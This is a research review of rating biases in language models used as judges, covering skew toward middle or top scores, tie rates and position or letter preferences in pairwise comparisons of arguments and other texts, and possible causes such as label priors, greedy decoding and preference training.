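Li and colleagues recorded which scores five language models favoured when judging chatbot answers, not arguments. They used 2,780 answers from one benchmark and 2,001 from another, and people had also scored every answer from 1 to 5. The prompt described each score and asked for written feedback before the number. DeepSeek-V3 gave a 5 to more than half of the answers. Mistral-Small, with 24 billion parameters, gave more 4s than people did, and GPT-4o also favoured 4. The two Qwen3 models had smoother distributions but still favoured certain scores.

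Superficial changes to the prompt altered many individual scores but hardly altered these preferences. When Li and colleagues listed the score descriptions from 5 down to 1, GPT-4o changed 23.63% of its scores on the first benchmark, but the shape of its distribution stayed the same because the upward and downward changes largely cancelled out. Qwen3-8B, the smallest judge, was the exception. It changed 46.22% of its scores, and its distribution shifted more clearly.

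Adding a scored sample answer had a larger effect. When the sample's score was between 1 and 4, DeepSeek-V3 and both Qwen3 models tended to give similar scores to the answers they were judging. A sample with a score of 5 changed between 35% and 49% of the scores, depending on the judge and benchmark. It didn't raise every score to 5, and it brought the judges' scores closest to the human ones.

A newer model's ratings were more concentrated at 4. GPT-5.2 scored 114,565 entries in *SkillCenter* (2026), a library of instructions for AI agents, from 1 to 5 for clarity, accuracy, usefulness and evidence. About 82.1% received a 4, and the average was 3.91. The library screens out clearly defective entries, which would explain some of the surplus of good scores, and there are no human scores for comparison. The paper describes the result as both score inflation and avoidance of extreme ratings,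 and a concentration of 4s on a five-point scale fits either description.

In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), four models scored the same solutions to research-level mathematics problems on a scale from 1 to 10. The two Qwen3 models, with 30 and 235 billion parameters, gave scores concentrated near 10, while the two GPT-OSS models used a wide part of the scale, so this difference came from the judges and not the solutions. GPT-OSS was also the harshest family on the persuasive essays, but that alone doesn't show it is harsh on everything.

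Some models avoid the middle of the scale when judging. *PRAIB* (2026) compares model ratings of scientific papers with those of human reviewers. DeepSeek's ratings clustered at 2 and 8, while the reviewers mostly gave scores from 3 to 6. GPT-5 was much closer to the reviewers at the upper end. Its share of 7s was 4.5 percentage points higher than theirs, and its share of 8s was 1.8 points lower.

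The most detailed measurements of drift away from the ends of a scale come from medicine. In the Clock Drawing Test, which screens for cognitive impairment, a patient draws a clock showing ten past eleven and a clinician scores it from 0 (not recognisable as a clock) to 5 (accurate). Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, gave 597 drawings to GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet, with a description of all six scores. They chose 100 drawings for each score except 0, for which only 97 were available, so an accurate judge would have used all six labels about equally often.

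GPT-5 came within one point of the reference score for 92% of the drawings, about the same as a vision model trained for the task (91%). But it gave too few 0s and 5s, mostly giving 1s and 4s instead. Of the 97 drawings with a reference score of 0, it scored 57 as 1 and only 34 as 0. Of the 100 with a reference score of 5, it scored 60 as 4 and only 22 as 5. GPT-5 showed the same pattern on 386 drawings from Thailand. Giving the models examples of every score reduced the pattern but did not eliminate it.

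Even an unbiased judge makes some errors towards the centre, so Zhang and colleagues compare GPT-5 with the trained vision model. GPT-5 erred towards the centre on 34.0% of the drawings and the vision model on 25.6%. Part of that gap may reflect GPT-5's lower overall accuracy, since its average error was 0.67 points and the vision model's was 0.52.

The low end of the scale offers better evidence of a bias against a label. Of the drawings that GPT-5 scored 0, 34 deserved a 0 and only 2 deserved a 1, so it could tell the two groups apart and still used the lowest score too seldom. The evidence at the high end is more ambiguous. Of the drawings that GPT-5 scored 5, 22 deserved a 5 and 26 deserved a 4. These figures suggest that it could hardly distinguish a 4 from a 5, because a judge that merely avoided the top score should still have given it more often to the better drawings. Zhang and colleagues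 argue instead that the model was able to give top scores and that the shortage was a scoring tendency, not a failure of perception.

The other three models were also too harsh on good drawings. Zhang and colleagues treat a score of 3 or less as a sign of impairment. Among drawings with a reference score of 4 or 5, GPT-5 gave 19% a score of 3 or less, GPT-5.4 55%, Claude 4 Sonnet 69% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 72%. The same judge can therefore pull scores towards the centre and also have a low average.

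### Where each skew appeared

| Skew | Arguments, speeches and persuasive essays | Other material |
|---|---|---|
| Towards the middle | GPT-3.5 with expert definitions; Mistral-22b in *ArgBench* | Gemma on TOEFL essays (mild); GPT-5 on clock drawings (away from both ends) |
| Towards the top | GPT-3.5 with novice definitions | GPT-4o, Mistral-Small and DeepSeek-V3 on chatbot answers; GPT-5.2 on agent instructions; Qwen3 on mathematics |
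| Towards the bottom | Larger models on debate speeches; Llama 3.1 and GPT-OSS on school essays | GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet on good clock drawings |

The two strongest middle-label skews on arguments both occurred on three-grade scales, where a judge that avoids the extremes has only one label left. On a five-point scale, the same judge can still choose 2, 3 or 4, and it will mostly choose 4 if it finds most items fairly good. Avoiding the extremes could therefore produce a middle-label skew on a short scale and an apparent high-label skew on a longer one. It cannot explain DeepSeek-V3's 5s or Qwen3's 10s, which are preferences for the top label. None of these studies tested one judge on the same arguments with scales of different lengths, so the effect of the scale has not been separated from the effects of the model and the material.

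Models skewed toward high ratings mostly when they judged chatbot answers, agent instructions and mathematical solutions. On debate speeches and persuasive essays, the larger models more often gave lower scores than people did. Among models rating arguments, GPT-3.5 skewed most clearly toward high ratings when given the novice prompt, but it gave mostly medium ratings when the prompt used the experts' definitions.

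## Comparing two arguments: too many ties or one favoured side

A tie in pairwise comparison corresponds to the middle grade. Some models give far more ties than people do, while others almost never give one and tend to favour the argument on one side. Ocampo and colleagues provide the fullest counts for arguments, from twelve open-weight models that judged every pair in Webis-ArgQuality-20.

### Twelve models and 13,952 pairs

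The 12 models belong to five families: Mistral, Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Olmo 2 and Command-R. Five are small (7 or 8 billion parameters), four are medium-sized and three are large (70 to 104 billion). Each model judged all 13,952 pairs separately for logical, rhetorical and dialectical quality, using a zero-shot, a few-shot and a chain-of-thought prompt for each. This gave 108 combinations of model, quality and prompt, and three runs of each produced more than 4.5 million verdicts.

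The software allowed the model to output only A, B or Tie. The "chain-of-thought" prompt lists three to five criteria and tells the model to think step by step, but the model could not write down any steps before answering. The name is therefore a little misleading, as the prompt differs from the zero-shot prompt mainly in its list of criteria.

The researchers set the temperature to 1, which leaves the model's label probabilities unsharpened, and took a majority vote over the three runs. If the runs gave three different labels, the final label was a tie. This rule barely affected the small models, whose labels were almost identical across runs. Mistral-7B gave the same label three times on every pair, so none of its ties came from the voting rule. This repetition doesn't prove that the model was certain, because a fixed random seed would also produce it. With the few-shot prompt, Mistral-22B's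 runs gave three different labels on 7.75% of pairs, averaged over the three dimensions, and 8.83% of its final labels were ties, so nearly nine in ten of those ties came from the voting rule.

Voting can also exaggerate a preference for one side. Suppose a model picks B with a probability of 80% in every run, whatever the pair. B then wins the majority vote on about 90% of the pairs, and all three runs agree on only about half of them. Mistral-22B's zero-shot results are similar: B won 90% of the majority votes, and the runs agreed on 49% of the pairs. In a single run, the model probably favoured B less often than the published shares suggest.

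The table shows a selection of the final labels.

| Judge | Quality | Prompt | A | B | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Logical | – | 44.60% | 40.99% | 14.41% |
| People | Rhetorical | – | 41.81% | 40.57% | 17.62% |
| People | Dialectical | – | 43.04% | 41.33% | 15.62% |
| Mistral-7B | Logical | Zero-shot | 9.07% | 10.34% | 80.59% |
| Mistral-7B | Logical | Chain-of-thought | 3.28% | 4.66% | 92.06% |
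| Mistral-7B | Logical | Few-shot | 4.34% | 94.64% | 1.02% |
| Mistral-7B | Rhetorical | Few-shot | 85.30% | 13.33% | 1.37% |
| Llama-8B | Dialectical | Zero-shot | 42.22% | 39.21% | 18.57% |
| Llama-8B | Dialectical | Few-shot | 81.12% | 18.56% | 0.32% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | Rhetorical | Zero-shot | 8.25% | 75.32% | 16.43% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | Rhetorical | Few-shot | 94.89% | 4.96% | 0.15% |
| Mistral-22B | Logical | Zero-shot | 2.29% | 89.54% | 8.18% |
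| Mistral-22B | Logical | Few-shot | 28.17% | 59.48% | 12.35% |
| Llama-70B | Logical | Zero-shot | 60.45% | 37.09% | 2.46% |
| Llama-70B | Rhetorical | Few-shot | 52.19% | 47.23% | 0.57% |
| Command-R-104B | Logical | Zero-shot | 72.72% | 14.85% | 12.43% |
| Command-R-104B | Dialectical | Zero-shot | 79.80% | 9.62% | 10.59% |

Smaller models were more likely to give the same label in most of their answers. One label made up more than 80% of the answers in 10 of the 45 settings with small models, 6 of the 36 with medium-sized models and 1 of the 27 with large ones. But three models, Mistral-7B, Olmo2-7B and Mistral-22B, account for 14 of these 17 settings. No label reached 80% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B or Command-R-7B in any setting. Llama-8B's zero-shot judgements of dialectical quality matched the human label shares more closely than those in any other setting in the study, with a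 total variation distance of 0.03.

The large models have a more uniform skew. They chose A more often than B in all 27 of their settings and called fewer ties than people did in 23 of them. Llama-70B called a tie in at most 4.23% of pairs, although it agreed best with people overall. Command-R-104B chose A more often than B by 49 to 75 percentage points, compared with 1 to 4 for people.

The pairs themselves cannot explain these leanings, because every model judged the same ones. On logical quality with the zero-shot prompt, Command-R-7B chose B in 63.56% of pairs, while the larger Command-R-104B chose A in 72.72%.

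The few-shot prompt, which adds solved examples, produced fewer ties than the zero-shot prompt in 26 of the 36 combinations of model and dimension. The former ties did not divide evenly between arguments A and B. Mistral-7B's answers shifted toward B on logical quality and toward A on rhetorical quality, while 62.97% of its answers on dialectical quality were still ties. Mixtral-8x7B's answers on rhetorical quality went from mostly B to almost all A.

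An unlucky choice of example can't easily explain this, since the examples differed across the 20 topics. The solved example in the prompt has "tie" in lower case, while the permitted answer is "Tie". This mismatch may have contributed to the loss of ties, but it would not explain why the answers moved to A in one case and to B in another. Examples also helped some models. Command-R-7B, for instance, called a tie in 9% to 11% of pairs without examples and in 17% to 18% with them, which is much closer to the human share.

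### How many ties are warranted

The right number of ties depends on how close the pairs are. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) reports a median tie rate of 11.4% when people compared models, rising to 21.1% when they had only a slight preference overall. The 14% to 18% tie rate for arguments is ordinary by that standard. The rate is a weaker guide to which individual pairs are ties, since a second crowdworker might have chosen different ones.

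Current models can also call too few ties. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), GPT-5 compared 7,000 pairs of responses, answering A, B or tie, and called a tie in 3.9% of them. When it scored each response separately from 0 to 100, it used only about 20 different values, so about 67% of pairs received equal scores. The responses were not arguments, but the difference shows how much the format alone can change the number of ties.

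The instructions matter too. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) tested judges on a task that resembles comparing the logical quality of two arguments. Both answers in each pair reach the same correct conclusion, but one omits or weakens a step in the supporting evidence and has citations that make it look well supported. Two annotators both preferred the complete answer in 91 of 100 pairs. The researchers told GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4-Flash, in increasingly strict terms, to ignore citations.

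The stricter prompts stopped the judges from rewarding citations, but they also turned some clear preferences into ties. This happened even with prompts less strict than the strictest one, which requires a tie when the answers are equally correct. The judges still picked the right answer at least 93% of the time when the other was plainly wrong, so testing only such easy pairs would not have revealed the problem.

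Zhao and colleagues separate three kinds of tie. A tie is correct when the two answers have the same content, and reasonable when people are also undecided. It loses information when people agree that one answer is better. The share of ties alone doesn't show how many are of each kind. Mistral-7B's 92% share must include many of the last kind, since people preferred one argument in about 86% of the pairs. However, a single crowdworker's preference is weaker evidence than agreement between two annotators.

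Some ties come from the researchers' rules, as with Mistral-22B. In *Do Emotions Really Affect Argument Convincingness?* (2025), eleven models judged each pair of arguments five times, and a pair without a majority counted as equally convincing. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026), models compared search results, and a verdict that changed when the two passages swapped places appeared as a tie. Tie rates there ranged from about 24% to over 45%. Under this rule, a judge that always answered B would have a tie rate of 100%, so its bias towards one side would look like a bias towards ties.

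### Why the letter and the place are hard to separate

Ocampo and colleagues always show Argument A first, and their instructions list the answer A before B. They report no run in which the two arguments swap places. Mistral-22B could therefore favour B because of the letter itself, because Argument B comes last, or because the instructions list that answer second.

Swapping the two arguments would not by itself show whether a judge favours a letter or a position. The table shows what a judge with only one fixed preference would pick in each of the four ways to present two arguments, X and Y.

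| Shown first | Shown second | Favours the letter B | Favours the second place |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, called A | Y, called B | Y | Y |
| Y, called A | X, called B | X | X |
| X, called B | Y, called A | X | Y |
| Y, called B | X, called A | Y | X |

The study has only the first row for each pair. A swap would add the second row, but that would not distinguish the two preferences, which differ only in the third and fourth rows.

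Liu, Liu and He (2024), in *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation*, made this separation for whole debates. They asked the November 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 which side had won each of 1,300 debates from debate.org. Each side spoke last in half of the debates, and the audience judged the last speaker the winner in half. The researchers varied the labels for the two sides and the order in which the final question listed them.

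GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both favoured the label that came second in the question. When the label for the side against the motion always came second, instead of being placed at random, GPT-3.5 changed 86 verdicts in favour of that side and 25 against it. GPT-4 changed 54 in favour and 6 against.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also favoured the letter B. With the order randomised, labelling the side against the motion B instead of A moved 178 of GPT-3.5's verdicts towards that side and 59 away from it. The same change moved 36 of GPT-4's verdicts towards that side and 4 away. GPT-3.5 showed little preference between M and N, which suggests that people's habit of using A and B as a ranked pair matters more than alphabetical order.

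The third preference was for the side that spoke last. With A and B as labels, GPT-3.5 chose that side in 64% of debates and GPT-4 in 55%, compared with 50% for the audience. This could add to a preference for B in a pair of short arguments, where the second argument also comes last. But the effect may not carry over, because the last speaker in a debate can answer everything the opponent has said.

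Models differ in which letter and which position they favour. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) found that most judges of chatbot answers favoured the first one. Studies of multiple-choice questions also disagree about whether letter or position has the stronger effect. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* attributes most of the skew to the letters, because removing them reduced it notably, while the effect of position varied from model to model. *When Benchmarks are Targets* (2024) repeated one of the tests behind that conclusion, in which the options are shuffled, and found it inconclusive because the effect differed so widely between models.

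### What happens when the order changes

Newer studies of arguments do vary the order, and the effects are large. *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies* (Labruna, Modzelewski and colleagues, 2026) used pairs of messages from Change My View, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. One message in each pair had changed the original poster's mind and the other had not. Four models had to name the more persuasive one, "Message 1" or "Message 2", and could not call a tie.

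| Judge | Correct when the winner is first | Correct when the winner is second | Correct in random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.70% | 81.67% | 55.78% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 31.35% | 85.13% | 57.87% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 37.55% | 78.07% | 57.62% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 35.44% | 84.01% | 60.35% |

These figures imply that the models chose the second message in 70% to 77% of all cases. The gap between the first two columns also shows that Gemini 1.5 Flash picked the second message in both orders for at least 41% of pairs, and Gemma for at least 54%. Random order hides this skew without removing it, because every model was right slightly more than half the time and so looks like a weak judge rather than a biased one.

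Labruna and colleagues gave up on direct comparison for this reason and had the models score each message separately. This removed the effect of order but did not make the verdicts more accurate. In the simplest version, three of the four models were right less often than in direct comparison with random order. The labels 1 and 2 also matched the messages' positions in the direct comparison, so the experiment doesn't show whether the models preferred a label or a position.

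Legal arguments allow a cleaner test of whether order matters, because the judge can answer with a name. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) gave 20 judge set-ups the facts of 15 appeal cases on which the real judges had disagreed. The model judges also read one argument for each party, written by different language models, and named the party that should win. The researchers then reversed the order of the parties and their arguments in the trials where GPT-4o had argued against GPT-5.1. They chose these two models because their arguments differed most in persuasiveness, which should leave the least room for order to matter.

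Between 11% and 58% of verdicts changed. The table also estimates how many would change from ordinary randomness alone, based on the share of trials in which a judge gave its usual answer when it had only the facts. If that share is 92%, two runs with the same prompt will disagree in 8% to 15% of cases, depending on whether the unusual answers are concentrated in a few cases or spread evenly.

| Judge | Verdict changed | First party won | Changes expected from randomness |
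|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, larger thinking budget | 11.2% | 51.3% | 8–15% |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 17.2% | 50.9% | 7–13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, larger thinking budget | 18.1% | 43.5% | 3–6% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 35.4% | 35.3% | 12–21% |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 57.8% | 51.3% | 28–40% |

Suttle and Lillis conclude that order affects almost all the judges beyond their normal instability. That conclusion is too strong for Gemini 3.1 Pro, because randomness alone could explain all of its changes. Randomness could not explain all the changes in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the two smaller models. This estimate of randomness assumes that a judge is about as consistent with arguments as without them, which the study did not test.

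Eight of the 20 set-ups had a statistically significant preference for either the first or the second party. Five favoured the second, including both versions of Claude Haiku 4.5, and three favoured the first. GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning changed the most verdicts but favoured neither party. More reasoning did not reliably reduce the changes. It nearly halved them for GPT-5-nano, but Qwen3-32B changed 25.9% of its verdicts with reasoning and 19.8% without.

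Mistral Small 3.2 had the strongest preference, choosing the second party in about 65% of trials. An earlier version, which Ocampo and colleagues call Mistral-22B, chose B in about 90% of pairs. A preference for the letter B cannot explain the legal verdicts, so argument position may have contributed to how often the older model chose B, though the two versions could differ.

Mistral-7B, the model with the most ties, was also sensitive to the order of the essays it compared. In *LCES* (2025), a system that scores essays from pairwise comparisons, Mistral-7B changed 51.4% of its verdicts on essays by English learners when the two essays were swapped. Larger models such as GPT-4o changed fewer verdicts.

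An older result on arguments is harder to interpret. *Persuasiveness of Generated Free-Text Rationales in Subjective Decisions* (Elaraby, Litman and colleagues, 2024) tested nine models on pairs of arguments that took the same side of an issue. The models were seven versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna, plus GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. All nine picked the annotated winner in only 30 of 400 pairs (7.5%) from one IBM dataset and 144 of 1,534 (9.4%) from IBM-Rank-30k.

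Side skew could produce such low figures, but so could ordinary errors. If one model always chose Argument 1 and another always chose Argument 2, the nine models would never all agree. Nine unbiased judges that were each right 75% of the time, with independent errors, would all be right on only 7.5% of pairs. Elaraby and colleagues wanted pairs on which the models agreed so they could compare the explanations, and did not report how often each model chose each side. Their prompt included one example won by Argument 1 and one won by Argument 2, to avoid favouring either side.

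The best evidence on order effects in the frontier models of 2026 comes from comparisons of chatbot responses rather than arguments. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), eight models judged pairs of responses containing advertising, answering A, B or tie. When the responses were swapped, GPT-5.4 changed 21% of its verdicts on average across the criteria if the advertising was labelled and 28% if it was not. Claude Opus 4.6 changed 30% and 32%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed 27% with labelled advertising. In their overall preferences, most of the models leaned towards B, Llama-4-Maverick leaned towards A, and only GPT-5.4 had no clear preference for either.

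The size of the effect can also vary within one model. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reports that order decided between 8% and 84% of choices across 27 test runs, with a median of 40%. For Llama 3.1 70B, order decided 72% of comparisons involving its own product descriptions and 26% of those involving other models' descriptions. A swap test on one kind of text therefore does not reliably predict how much order will affect the same judge on another kind.

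## Why models prefer some labels

Order can matter a great deal for one kind of text and little for another because a model's preference for a label competes with the evidence in the text. For an item *x* and two labels *y* and *z*, the balance is roughly

> log [*P*(*y* | *x*) / *P*(*z* | *x*)] ≈ evidence in *x* for *y* over *z* + log [prior(*y*) / prior(*z*)]

The left side is the log-odds of the two labels, the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. The last term comes from the label prior and is the same for every item. Adding logarithms means multiplying odds. Suppose a judge's prior favours "medium" over "high" by 3 to 1. If the text of an argument favours "high" by 2 to 1, the judge still leans towards "medium" by 3 to 2. If the text favours "high" by 9 to 1, the judge leans towards "high" by 3 to 1. The prior decides the outcome when the evidence is weak, as it often is for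 arguments of similar quality.

Statistical models of pairwise judges take this form. *OSCAR* (2026), a method for correcting rankings, puts the difference in quality and the effect of position into one logistic formula. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) uses a similar formula, and *BayesJudge* (2026) estimates the position term for three judges of news summaries:

| Judge | Position term | Chose the first place in both orders | Chose the second place in both orders |
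|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.11 | 38 pairs | 68 pairs |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.57 | 27 pairs | 273 pairs |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −2.35 | 1 pair | 794 pairs |

If these terms are log-odds, as in an ordinary logistic model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash picks the first of two equally good summaries 47% of the time, GPT-4o-mini 36% and Claude Haiku 4.5 9%.

The formula predicts that order should matter less as the gap in quality grows. *Language Models Should be Used to Surface the Unwritten Code of Science* (2025) tests this with pairs of research papers. When the gap between the papers' review scores was larger, verdicts were more likely to stay the same after the order was swapped. The effect was statistically significant but weak, perhaps because the researchers had deliberately chosen pairs that differed substantially in quality, which left few close cases.

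A strong prior can also make a judge look insensitive to quality. If an analyst ignores the order of the texts, the judge's apparent response to a small difference in quality is its true response multiplied by 1 − *D*², according to *OSCAR*. *D* is the difference between the judge's chances of picking the first and the second of two equal texts. A position term of −2.35 makes *D* about 0.83 in size and 1 − *D*² about 0.32, so the judge seems to respond to quality about a third as strongly as it does.

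### How greedy choice magnifies a small lean

Many evaluations use greedy choice, in which the software takes the likeliest label and ignores the other probabilities. Suppose a judge gives "low" a probability of 0.25, "medium" 0.40 and "high" 0.35 on every item. The label distribution then depends on how the software turns these probabilities into answers:

| Method | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
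| Sampling at temperature 1 | 25% | 40% | 35% |
| Sampling at temperature 0.3 | 11% | 54% | 35% |
| Greedy choice | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Sampling at temperature *T* raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to 1. Low temperatures therefore favour the likeliest label, and greedy choice, the extreme case, always picks it. Counting greedy labels therefore doesn't show how strongly a judge prefers a label. The judge in the example prefers "medium" to "high" by only five percentage points, but its greedy answers are the same as those of a judge that is certain of "medium" every time.

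Picking the most likely label also hides differences between arguments. If a second argument gets probabilities of 0.35, 0.40 and 0.25, both arguments receive "medium", although their average grades are 2.10 and 1.90 on a scale from 1 to 3. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) measured this loss on pairs of chatbot responses that models scored from 1 to 9. Taking the most likely score produced ties on 17% of pairs for GPT-4o and 35% for Llama-3.1-8B. On those tied pairs, the average of the full distribution favoured the better response 72% of the time for GPT-4o and 69% for Llama-3.1-8B, counting a remaining tie as half right. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) also found that scores based on the whole distribution usually did better than a single decoded score.

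For some models, though, the probabilities are already so lopsided that sampling changes little. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o to answer A with a probability of 70% and B with a probability of 30%. At temperature 1, it answered A in all 200 calls. When they swapped the percentages, it switched to B. The model followed the instruction about which answer should be more common, but behaved as if it always chose its most probable answer. On some of their tasks, the log-odds of the top answer over the next exceeded 14. A gap of 14 would need a temperature of nearly 17 to produce a 70/30 split, and OpenAI's interface allows at most 2.

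### Label words, prompt and domain

*Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (Fei, Hou and colleagues, 2023) divides label bias into three types by source. One of these, vanilla-label bias, comes from the label words themselves. A model may prefer "medium" to "middling" because "medium" is a more common word. The paper cites earlier work that found a high correlation between how often GPT-3 chose a label name and how frequent that name was.

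Context-label bias comes from the rest of the prompt, including the template, the examples and their order. In Ocampo and colleagues' argument comparisons, adding solved examples turned Mistral-7B's surplus of ties on logical quality into a surplus of B's. Scale ratings can shift too. In *LLM Judges Are Unreliable*, Padolsey describes a model that gave an argument 5 out of 5 for clarity when clarity was the only criterion, but gave the same argument 4 when it scored other criteria at the same time. The prompt probably caused the drop, although a single case could also reflect chance. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026) found that the balance of "Yes" and "No" among a judge's examples could raise its scores on video question answering but not lower them.

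Domain-label bias comes from the vocabulary of the items. Fei and colleagues tested for it with GPT-J (6 billion parameters) on tweets labelled "hate" or "neutral". When they replaced the tweet with random English words, the model had no preference for either label. When they drew the random words from the tweets instead, it gave "hate" a probability of 0.95 and "neutral" 0.05. The words were in random order and expressed no opinion, so the vocabulary alone must have caused the shift. Fei and colleagues measure this bias as the total variation distance between the two sets of label probabilities, which is 0.45 here if the English words give exactly equal probabilities.

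A set of film reviews showed no such shift. The bias disappeared when the researchers renamed the labels "X" and "Y", or "favor" and "against", so it depends on an association between the domain's vocabulary and particular label words.

Increasing the size of GPT-3 models, up to 175 billion parameters, did not reliably improve their performance on three datasets with severe domain-label bias. Domain-context calibration, a correction based on the random-word test, raised the average macro-F1 score of the instruction-tuned text-davinci-002 from 58.5 to 71.9 on three sets of tweets. Macro-F1 averages a measure of accuracy across labels. All these models date from 2022 or earlier, and the tasks did not include judging argument quality.

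The vocabulary of a debate could have a similar effect. Words such as "murder" and "execution" in arguments about the death penalty might pull a judge towards "low" more than the words in arguments about school uniforms would. No one seems to have run the random-word test on argument grades, which would mean having a judge grade random strings of words from each debate. The strings are equally meaningless, so any difference in grades between the debates would come from their vocabulary, while equal grades would count against vocabulary as a cause.

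### Three explanations for high grades

A surplus of high grades could come from the ratings in a model's training text. Online reviews tend to be favourable, so a model trained on many of them may be more likely to answer a request for a rating with a 4 or a 5. The link between word frequency and GPT-3's choices supports this only indirectly. Models don't seem to favour these numbers outside ratings. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, calculated the probability of every answer when open-weight models were told to give a random integer. When the range was 1 to 5, instruction-tuned models were most likely to answer 3 in 30 of 33 settings, and they almost never answered 5. If these models favour 5 in ratings, the request for a rating must be the cause.

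One way to test directly whether models prefer labels that are common in their training data is to count the ratings in an open corpus, then check whether a model trained only on that corpus gives ratings in the same proportions when the prompt contains no item to judge. If most ratings in the corpus were high but the model did not favour high ratings, that would be evidence against the explanation. The explanation appears to be untested for grades of arguments.

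Models may also learn to treat a higher number as better, regardless of how the prompt defines the scale. Padolsey, an engineer at the Collective Intelligence Project, proposes this to explain why models understate bad traits. On a scale where 5 meant the most sexism, the average score for one text was 1.68. When letters replaced the numbers and A meant high sexism, the average for the same text was 3.17.

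That result is consistent with judges avoiding high numbers for something bad, but it doesn't isolate the cause. An A is also the best grade at school, so a judge that gives grades their usual meaning should have avoided it too. The scale reversal described earlier, in which 1 becomes "excellent" and 5 becomes "poor", separates the number from its meaning more cleanly. The drop in agreement after reversal shows that the numbers affect judges' grades, but not which numbers they favor. If models treat high numbers as good, their grades should look harsher after the reversed scores are converted back. If the average doesn't change, that would count against the explanation. Running this test on arguments would require only a new prompt, but no one seems to have done it.

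Preference training, in which developers adjust a model towards responses that people or other models prefer, could also make a judge generous. If approving responses win more often, the model may learn to approve. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) compares base models, which have learned only to continue text, with their instruction-tuned versions. Scores for benevolence, universalism and agreeableness rose in 11 of 12 comparisons, by an average of 0.88 points. But these scores come from the models' descriptions of themselves, and a model can learn to describe itself as kind without learning to praise weak arguments.

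The evidence on arguments is thinner. *Contextualizing Argument Quality Assessment with Relevant Knowledge* (Deshpande, Sourati and colleagues, 2023) describes feedback on arguments written by GPT-3.5, which sometimes stayed neutral or positive. One argument called libertarianism a justification for greed and exploitation, but the feedback treated it as a defence of libertarianism and asked for examples of its benefits. Deshpande and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's safety measures cause this tendency but did not test it. The example is also weak evidence that GPT-3.5 would have graded the argument too highly, because the mistake was about which position the argument defended.

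Harsh judges are evidence against any theory that preference training always makes models generous. The larger models gave low scores to debate speeches and school essays. In *PsychAgent* (2026), a study of AI counsellors, the Gemini-3 judge scored on average 0.022 points below one human rater and 0.043 below another. Compared with the first rater, it scored two of the counsellors slightly higher and a third 0.170 points lower. A fair test would compare the same model's grades for the same arguments before and after preference training. Preference training would fail as an explanation for generous grading if the share of high grades did not rise, or rose just as much after training that used no preferences.

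### Middle grades as a hedge

The middle grade can be a sensible answer even when it is unlikely to be right. Suppose a judge is unsure about an argument and assigns probabilities of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 to grades 1, 2 and 3. Grade 2 is the least likely, but it can never be more than one grade off:

| Answer | Chance of being right | Expected absolute error | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
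| 1 | 40% | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 20% | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 40% | 1.0 | 1.8 |

Answering grade 1 gives an expected absolute error of 0.2 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.0, and answering grade 2 gives 0.4 × 1 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.8. A judge should therefore answer 2 to minimize its average error, but 1 or 3 to maximize its chance of being exactly right.

Basic language-model training doesn't reward a prediction of "2" for being near a correct "3". A model's tendency to avoid extreme ratings would therefore have to come from later training that rewards near misses, or from imitating people who avoid them. Zhang and colleagues hypothesize that models may pick up this tendency through preference training.

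They tested two other explanations for the shortage of extreme scores on clock drawings. One was that GPT-5 lacked a clear standard for each score. To test this, they gave it 30 scored drawings as examples, five for each score. The share of the best drawings that received a 5 rose from 22% to 52%, but the share of the worst that received a 0 rose only from 35% to 41%. Unclear standards therefore seem to explain much of the shortage of 5s but little of the shortage of 0s.

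The other explanation was that medical language made the model cautious about extreme judgments. When Zhang and colleagues removed that language, the share of the best drawings that received a 5 fell to 5%, and the share of the worst that received a 0 barely changed, at 37%, which caution about a diagnosis can't easily explain. They conclude that the tendency to avoid extreme scores is intrinsic to current models, although the examples removed much of it at one end of the scale.

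A label prior, meaning a preference for some labels regardless of the item, could produce middle grades even when a model isn't hedging. The models in Ansari's study had nothing to judge and so no error to avoid, but the instruction-tuned versions still favoured 3 on a range from 1 to 5. Base models chose each endpoint only about 60% as often as they chose each number in between, on average, and the tuned models almost never chose the endpoints.

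However, that prior does not simply carry over to judging. Ansari's tests included small Qwen3 models, but larger Qwen3 models gave mathematics solutions many scores near 10, the top of the scale. Models asked for a random number may also favour numbers that look random, and the endpoint of a scale does not look random.

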